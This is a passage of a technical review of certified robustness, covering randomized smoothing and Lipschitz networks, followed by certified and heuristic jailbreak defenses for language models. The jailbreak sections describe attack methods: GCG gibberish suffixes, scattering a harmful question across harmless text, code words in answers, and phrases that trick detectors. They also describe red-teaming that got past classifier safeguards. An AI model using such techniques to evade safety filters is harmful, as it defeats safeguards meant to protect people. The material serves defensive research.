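The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, which ordinary networks do badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. Adding more noise allows certificates at larger radii but lowers accuracy. At σ = 0.25, standard accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. At σ = 0.5, standard accuracy was 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1 was 37%. At σ = 1, standard accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. With 500 test images, each figure has a sampling error of up to about four percentage points either way.

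*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%, 14 percentage points above the previous best for any method, without training any models. The method passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise, and gives the cleaned image to a standard classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

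Later work still uses this combination as a baseline. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) pairs the same kind of denoiser with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on unaltered photographs, and tests whether denoising in several steps helps. The extra steps add their own randomness, which lowers clean accuracy. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further.

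### Lipschitz networks

Smoothing needs so many samples because no practical method can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly. A Lipschitz network avoids sampling by having a known limit on how fast its scores can change. If F(x) is the list of class scores for image x, then F is L-Lipschitz when

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images. With L = 1, moving the image by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1. The most damaging change lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which closes the gap between them √2 times as fast. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

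(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L).

A 1-Lipschitz network with a gap of 0.5 between its top two scores has a certified radius of 0.35. The certificate holds with certainty and takes one forward pass, because the network already computes both scores when it classifies the image.

Most ordinary networks also satisfy some limit L, but its value is unknown, and multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a huge overestimate. A large gap alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to 0. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

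Designers control L by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product of the limits is also 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the limit is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they preserve the length of every vector. This makes each layer's limit 1 and keeps the computed limit close to the network's real sensitivity. Training must also reward large gaps, because a 1-Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy would have valid certificates with radii close to zero.

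The two methods are closely related because applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed classifier's vote share produces a 1/σ-Lipschitz score for any base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' radius follows directly from this bound. Smoothing is more flexible because its bound comes from the noise, while a Lipschitz network's bound comes from its architecture. Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies functions of the input together and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with built-in certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, whereas smoothing can use an unmodified transformer.

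### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones improved little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters. Earlier methods recomputed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters throughout training, which took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead updates the matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation at each step. It approximates the rotation with a short series and resets the matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

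The network must also combine information from neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances can only shift the image, possibly flipping its sign. They therefore drop convolutions. LipNeXt moves some channels one position up, down, left or right, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

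For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of two radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. The smoothing results are for comparison:

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 57% | 37% |
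| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 88.6% before smoothing | 71% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 is eight points higher than the previous Lipschitz model's. At radius 36/255, it is only half a point higher than that of a model with 86 million parameters, which was trained on additional generated images that LipNeXt did not use. Doubling LipNeXt from one billion to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255.

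These results partly answer whether certified networks can benefit from scale, a question that interval training left open. LipNeXt benefits if it also has enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images and 512 million parameters, standard accuracy was 92.7% and certified accuracy was 55.8%.

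On ImageNet, smoothing is still much more accurate than Lipschitz networks. In 2019, smoothing a standard 50-layer network already gave a certified accuracy at radius 1 that was 15 percentage points higher than LipNeXt's is now. Using smoothing, Carlini and colleagues certify 71% of images at a radius three and a half times the one at which LipNeXt certifies 41%.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because up to one in a thousand of its certificates may be false. This objection is weak because the risk can be made much smaller with only slightly shorter radii. With 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, reducing the risk α from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius from 1.91 to 1.77. Their objection about computation is stronger, because a system that must certify every image can run LipNeXt once per image, while smoothing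 needs thousands of runs.

LipNeXt's certificates are also less certain than its proof implies. The proof requires exactly orthogonal matrices, but LipNeXt is trained in a 16-bit number format, which introduces rounding errors. If rounding raised the Lipschitz bound of each of its 32 layers from 1 to 1.01, the bound for the whole network could reach 1.37, and the stated radii would be up to 37% too large. Nobody has shown that errors of this size occur, but Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee now depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

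While building a formally verified replacement for an earlier Lipschitz certifier, researchers found exploitable flaws in the original. In one demonstration, the original code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found far more adversarial examples within that distance than valid certificates would allow. A more general danger is that the usual method of estimating a matrix's largest stretch factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes every certified radius too large.

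### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees per pixel

The certificates for interval-trained networks covered changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255 to every pixel at once. An ℓ2 certificate covers a ball, and converting it to a per-pixel guarantee means finding the largest cube that fits inside. Changing each of an image's d values by ε gives a total ℓ2 change of ε√d, so a certificate of ℓ2 radius r guarantees a per-pixel change of up to r/√d.

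An ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A radius of 1 guarantees

1/388 ≈ 0.0026 ≈ 0.66/255

per pixel. Images normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this is less than the smallest possible change. LipNeXt's radius of 36/255 guarantees less than a tenth of one step. Covering 8/255 on every pixel would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, about four times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results.

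An ℓ2 radius of 1 still covers many attacks on part of an image. The guarantee holds if an attacker changes 65,025 values, or 43% of them, by one step each, or about 1,000 values by eight steps each. But it provides no useful guarantee against small changes to every pixel.

The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, because a 32×32 image has only 3,072 values. LipNeXt's radius of 108/255 converts to about 1.95/255 per pixel, close enough for a rough comparison with AD-CERT, the interval-trained network, at 2/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower (55.8% against 65.08%), but its standard accuracy is higher (92.7% against 79.21%). LipNeXt also had generated training images and a much larger network. A developer who wants certificates for small per-pixel changes might reasonably prefer LipNeXt, even though it was optimized for a different perturbation set.

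### Proven limits on smoothing

Could a different kind of noise give better per-pixel certificates? Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the improvement can be a constant factor at most for a broad family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. For any noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, they showed that the certified per-pixel radius is at most

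σ / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes and p₁ is at least 1/2. At a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

This is because random noise partly cancels across the input's d values, while an attacker can shift them all in the same direction. Suppose the attacker raises each value by ε. Their sum rises by dε, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. For a classifier that uses only the sum, the attack outweighs the noise once ε is well above σ/√d. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier that would produce the observed votes, including one that uses only the sum.

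Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reached a similar conclusion for any noise distribution. To guarantee a per-pixel radius ε for all base classifiers, the average squared noise on 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to dε², so on large enough images the noise overwhelms the picture. For example, with Gaussian noise and 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel. Cohen and colleagues' accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.

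*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found much theory about this problem but little work on solving it. Higher resolution does not necessarily make the problem worse, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 photograph cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves a recognizable 56×56 picture. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise as the smaller one, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d and keeps the per-pixel radius about the same.

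For ℓ2 attacks, Kumar and colleagues found no such dependence on d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a 2021 theorem that is consistent with this finding, despite containing a factor of 1/√d. The theorem limits the ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is around 5σ at any resolution.

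All these limits apply to certificates that use only the votes. A method that also used information about the particular network could exceed them, but it would lose smoothing's main advantage, which is that it works with any classifier.

### Certified and empirical curves in HyCAS

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (May 2026) tried to combine the two approaches. Their network, HyCAS, uses layers with controlled Lipschitz limits and adds random noise to the input and inside the network. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they plotted certified accuracy against the ℓ2 radius beside empirical accuracy against the size of per-pixel attacks. Both curves fall as the perturbations grow. The empirical curve is well above the certified one even for small perturbations, and the gap widens for large ones.

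Dhar and colleagues attribute the gap at small sizes to conservative certificates, and the widening to the mismatch between ℓ2 guarantees and per-pixel attacks. These causes can't be distinguished from the plot, because its two curves cover different perturbation sets. The chest X-ray results are similar. HyCAS classified 86.9% correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, while its highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was 41.4%. The attacks allowed larger ℓ2 changes than the certificates covered, since changing every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.7 even on a 32×32 color image. Either most images without certificates are stable in practice, or the attacks were too weak, which is a common problem in testing randomized defenses.

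There are reasons to doubt the certified figures and one step of the proof. For Cohen and colleagues' method at σ = 0.5, the HyCAS comparison lists 0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, where Cohen and colleagues measured 37%. It also lists certificates at radius 1.5 for σ = 0.25, but the standard formula cannot give a radius that large with 100,000 votes. In the proof, each block of HyCAS can amplify a change by up to a factor of 2. Dhar and colleagues state that a stack of blocks has the same limit, but such limits normally multiply, so ten blocks would have a limit of 1,024.

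### Whether certificates make a system more secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and could even reduce it. They start by noting that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Papers usually describe the radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, which is true only if the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with probability 0.75, which is useless even though all its predictions have certificates.

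A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with an image. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified radius of 0.5, and an attacker changes it by 0.9, so that the model labels it "dog". The altered photograph can have its own certificate, and the system does not have the original to compare it with. Tampered images may tend to have smaller radii because they lie near a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. Certificates can also help attackers, who learn that no change within the radius will work and can start searching just outside it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

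Their next premise concerns attacks outside the perturbation set. They prove a general version of the √d conversion and conclude that an attacker can evade a certificate by using a different norm to measure changes. Rotations and shifts also usually fall outside the certificate.

The last premise is that people rely too much on the word "guarantee". Cullen and colleagues worry that operators will drop other safeguards and that developers will stop improving the model, and they call the result security theater. They compare it with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee limiting how much a published result can reveal about one person, which companies may be tempted to use as advertising.

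Certificates still rule out some attacks that would otherwise be possible, and using them doesn't require removing any other defense. Cullen and colleagues accept that incomplete protection can improve security, but they expect the misleading presentation to outweigh the benefit. They answer the objection that current methods are for specialists who understand the limits by pointing out that specialists pass results on to managers and customers who may not understand them.

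The mathematical premises are correct, but they prove less than Cullen and colleagues suggest. If the image a system receives has a certified radius of 1, every image within a distance of 1 gets the same label, including the original if the attacker changed it by less than that. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place, but it rules out the possibility that an attack of that size changed the label. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known budget, but the harder problem is that usually nothing forces an attacker to stay within that budget.

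The premise about overreliance is a prediction about behavior, supported mostly by analogy. Cullen and colleagues cite no study of people who operate certified classifiers. The warning is reasonable, but it does not establish that certificates have made any system less secure.

The reply about partial protection has two weaknesses. Blocking one kind of attack helps only if the alternatives are harder, and per-pixel attacks are no harder than ℓ2 attacks, since an attacker can switch PGD from ℓ2 to per-pixel changes by altering how the program clips each step. The reply also leaves out the accuracy lost to certification. At radius 1, LipNeXt misclassifies 59% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and those errors affect every user even when nobody attacks.

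Partial protection is worth having when something outside the model limits the attacker to the certified region and the loss of accuracy is small. A sensor with a known maximum error might meet the first condition, but a public service that accepts any uploaded photograph does not. A developer with a suitable application would still have little help choosing a method, because the field's main verification competition compares interval-style verifiers and leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues judged that certification research was still at a low level of technology readiness and lacked shared, audited code like that available for differential privacy.

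## Jailbreak defenses for language models

Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, but the methods that certify image classifiers have no direct counterpart for language models.

### Why image certificates do not carry over

An image certificate relies on small pixel changes preserving what an image shows. If every pixel moves by at most 8/255, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label is the same throughout the perturbation set. Text is made of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and an attacker can only add, remove or replace them. A perturbation set of all prompts within three token changes would include prompts that deserve a different answer, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. It would also leave out most rewordings of the original request, since a paraphrase can change every token and keep the same meaning.

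The goal of the attack is also harder to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that image researchers limited how much an attack could change an image because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the natural perturbation set S in the formula for robust training is all possible text, which sets no useful limit. The loss L also has no formal definition, because whether an answer is harmful depends on context and judgment.

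Researchers test jailbreak defenses by asking another language model to judge the target model's answers. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers can fool them. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing harmful answers, because the judge misses them too.

Certified methods avoid these problems by proving a narrower claim. They usually start from a harmful prompt that a particular filter or model already handles correctly, and prove that a limited set of edits to the prompt will not change the result.

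### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a certified defense called erase-and-check. It is meant to stop attacks like Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

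Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt P. If erase-and-check tries every deletion of up to d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check must also flag the altered prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an incoming prompt of 40 tokens, the counts are:

| Where the added tokens may be | Checks for up to 6 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
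|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | 7 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as the filter. It took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover one block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in it, and 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT. For 120 successes out of 120, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows a failure rate of up to 2.5% on similar prompts. DistilBERT's training prompts came from the same collection, so its accuracy on requests written in another style could be much lower.

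The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords a request until the filter misses it, the result is a new prompt P, and the certificate does not apply to it. The method also causes some false alarms that a better filter cannot remove. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a harmful question when its ending is deleted, so a filter that correctly flags the shorter question makes erase-and-check flag the longer one. Such cases were rare among the safe prompts that ChatGPT wrote for the tests. When erase-and-check deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, it labeled 97% of these prompts correctly with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

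Kumar and colleagues also offered faster versions without a guarantee, noting that many applications may not need one. One version checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge decides which responses are jailbroken, and SmoothLLM returns a response that agrees with the majority. The idea came from the fragility of GCG's suffixes. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

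The guarantee needs a stronger assumption, that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k characters of the suffix change. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changed characters in the suffix. The probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

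SmoothLLM's guarantee depends heavily on k, the number of characters in the attacker's suffix that must change for the attack to fail. For example, a 240-character prompt might end with a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM might make ten copies and change 24 characters in each. If k is 8, each copy has an 86% chance of neutralizing the attack, and SmoothLLM blocks it 99.9% of the time. If k is 13, those figures fall to 14% and 0.7%. The value of k depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. Smoothing for images, by contrast, assumes only a limit on the size of the attacker's change.

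Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell exponentially but did not drop to zero. One of their fitted curves is

0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043,

which gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and never falls below 4.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. For this curve, they set k to 10 and ε to 0.10.

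The new assumption is more realistic, but the value of ε comes from attacks that Kumarappan and Mehrotra ran. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to SmoothLLM's random changes. PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, still worked after more changes than GCG did, so it would need a higher k. A new attack could need an even higher k. The resulting probability therefore summarizes how SmoothLLM performs against known attacks, which is the same kind of evidence that supports a heuristic defense.

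### Certificates for any token replacement

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved bounds that need no assumption about how fragile the attack is. They add random noise to a safety detector's input and calculate how much replacing any d tokens could reduce the share of noisy copies that the detector flags.

In one version, the noise hides each token with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a noisy copy of the attacked prompt can match a noisy copy of the original only when the noise hides all d of them, which has probability βᵈ. If the detector flagged a share p of the original's copies, the guaranteed share after the attack is

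p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1, even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original prompt is only guaranteed to flag at least 1% of copies after two replacements and 0.01% after four. To certify anything useful, Chen and colleagues had to treat a prompt as harmful when the detector flagged as few as 46 in a million noisy copies. At that threshold, this version cannot certify more than four replacements, even if the detector flags all of a million copies.

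The certified radii were small. With noise that replaces tokens at random, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful prompts, with a million samples per prompt. In a separate test of suffix attacks, the kind of noise SmoothLLM uses gave an average radius of 5.26 characters, but GCG-style suffixes are usually about 20 tokens long.

Better proofs would not help much on short prompts. If a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, replacing two tokens can make it harmless. A correct detector would have to change its answer, so its guarantee could cover at most one token replacement.

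Attacks give little information about how robust these randomized defenses are. Chen and colleagues built a strong attack that had full access to the defended system and could add 20 tokens to a request. It reduced the refusal rates of four defenses without randomness to 0–2%, although they had often refused more than 90% of attacks built without knowledge of them. SmoothLLM, which is randomized, still refused 62–68% of the time. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness of randomized detectors to be much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to add a phrase such as "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous", which makes a harmful request look harmless to a detector. The randomness probably kept the search from finding successful attacks, as it had with several image defenses in 2018.

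Several methods from 2026 continue this work. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly remove parts of the user's text while keeping the structural parts of the prompt fixed, and train the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama 3, this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on ordinary requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that change characters. The 1.2% was measured in tests, and the certificate still covers only a limited number of changed tokens, which excludes a full paraphrase. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of smoothing defenses that also applies to models available only through an online service. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional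 Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates to multi-turn conversations.

### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to verify such classifiers without measuring distances between texts. A typical guardrail converts a text into a long list of numbers, x, and its last layer computes the score

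σ(w · x + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ is an increasing function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The guardrail flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verified only this last layer.

They trained three guardrails themselves, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one, recorded the values of x, and drew boxes around them. The lowest score in a box is always at one corner, which they found by calculating

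Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's limits in dimension i. This is interval arithmetic on a single linear layer, where it is exact. Whether they used one large box or several smaller ones, the verification found a point that the guardrail would wrongly pass as harmless, for all three models.

They also fitted bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the same points and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold. They did this for the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless texts, and again for one low enough to catch all 100 toxic test texts:

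| Guardrail | Toxic test texts caught | Certified share | Certified share, low threshold | Harmless test texts flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. BERT's certified share of 100% has little practical use because the guardrail flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts at that threshold.

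The calculations for the boxes are correct, but they prove little about real prompts. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts already had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold, so a single box containing all the samples was certain to fail the test. Kezins and colleagues reasonably present these low scores as evidence that the failures are real, but the scores come from ordinary testing, which would have exposed the same weakness without the proof.

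A failure point in a box does not by itself show that a jailbreak exists. The boxes have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and are mostly empty space that text may never reach. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert a failure point back into a prompt, so nobody can check whether it corresponds to a toxic text, a harmless one, or no text at all.

A successful verification would not have proved much either, because the regions are built from samples. When Kezins and colleagues built a box for Llama from 9,900 of the toxic texts, it contained only 23% of the toxic texts they had held back. An attacker would also try to move x out of the region, and the verification did not cover the part of the model that turns a prompt into x.

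The probabilistic certificates also describe only the fitted distribution, and nothing proves that real toxic texts follow it. The results suggest a poor fit. Of the three guardrails, Llama's caught every toxic test text but had a certified share of only 80%, while GPT-2's caught the fewest and had the highest certified share.

### Refusal training and Constitutional Classifiers

Deployed chatbots rely on heuristic defenses. The most basic is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. It is weak on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only refusal training blocked 14% of a set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated most of the other published defenses tested.

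Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that Anthropic developed to protect its Claude models. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model generates example prompts and answers for each topic, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The developers then train one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The second classifier updates its score after each token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

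Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, although nine contained answers to more than six.

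Many of the successful attacks exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that contained enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system. This weakness is a practical consequence of having no formal definition of harm.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version blocked more than 95% of the chemical-weapons jailbreaks while adding only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. But the participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the version with the low refusal rate did not undergo that human testing.

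### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across a long, harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which the answer classifier could not interpret without seeing the prompt.

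These attacks also made the model less capable. In one test, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

The new design reads each answer together with its prompt. To reduce costs, a very small classifier called a linear probe first reads internal values that the protected model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs, using eight target questions. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

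| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

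Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions. Four such jailbreaks were found in the earlier design, taking an average of 27 hours each.

The compute savings are large and well measured, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable per attempt, the last would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, which weakens the comparison further. For the two-stage design without a probe, the paid participants found no jailbreak that got every question answered, but experts outside the program later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

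Even so, these classifiers meet practical requirements that the certified methods do not. The final system refuses one request in 2,000 and checks whole conversations, including paraphrases and coded language. By comparison, Chen and colleagues needed a million samples to certify a single prompt against the replacement of about two tokens.

### Results from late 2026

Anthropic used classifiers again for Claude Fable 5, released in mid-2026. When they flag a request, such as one about cybersecurity, the system sends it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. According to Puresource News, red-teamers spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and at least 95% of early sessions never used the weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the range of biology questions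 that triggered the switch was sometimes comically broad.

Soon after launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The dispute is hard to settle without an agreed definition of a successful jailbreak. Another technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but the figure does not cover other techniques.

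A classifier gives no protection while it is switched off, even if it is certified. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described an 11-month period during which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

Anthropic has since added a layer of misuse detection, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after every response. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found.

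The most important change in late 2026 was in automated attacks. Rando and colleagues had written in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst jailbreaks. In November 2026, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！*, an article on the Chinese technology site 智东西 (Zhidongxi), reported results for Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built with Claude. Human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks attacking a biosecurity classifier, and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than they had in 23 of 24 biosecurity settings, and tied in the other. In cybersecurity tests, it broke through the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking from 30 minutes to three and a half hours for each.

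In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some harmless requests. But Anvil's results make the earlier human red-teaming figures harder to rely on, because a classifier that withstood 1,700 hours of attack by people might withstand only a few hours against a system like Anvil.

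## Conformal prediction against ad hoc confidence scores

Most mistakes that deployed models make involve no attacker. For example, a classifier mislabels a blurred scan or an unusual question, and the harm depends largely on whether anyone had a reason to check the answer. Developers therefore attach a confidence score to each answer and act on it by rule of thumb. Conformal prediction uses the same score to build a set of answers with guaranteed coverage.

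### Softmax thresholds and temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a raw score z for every label. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

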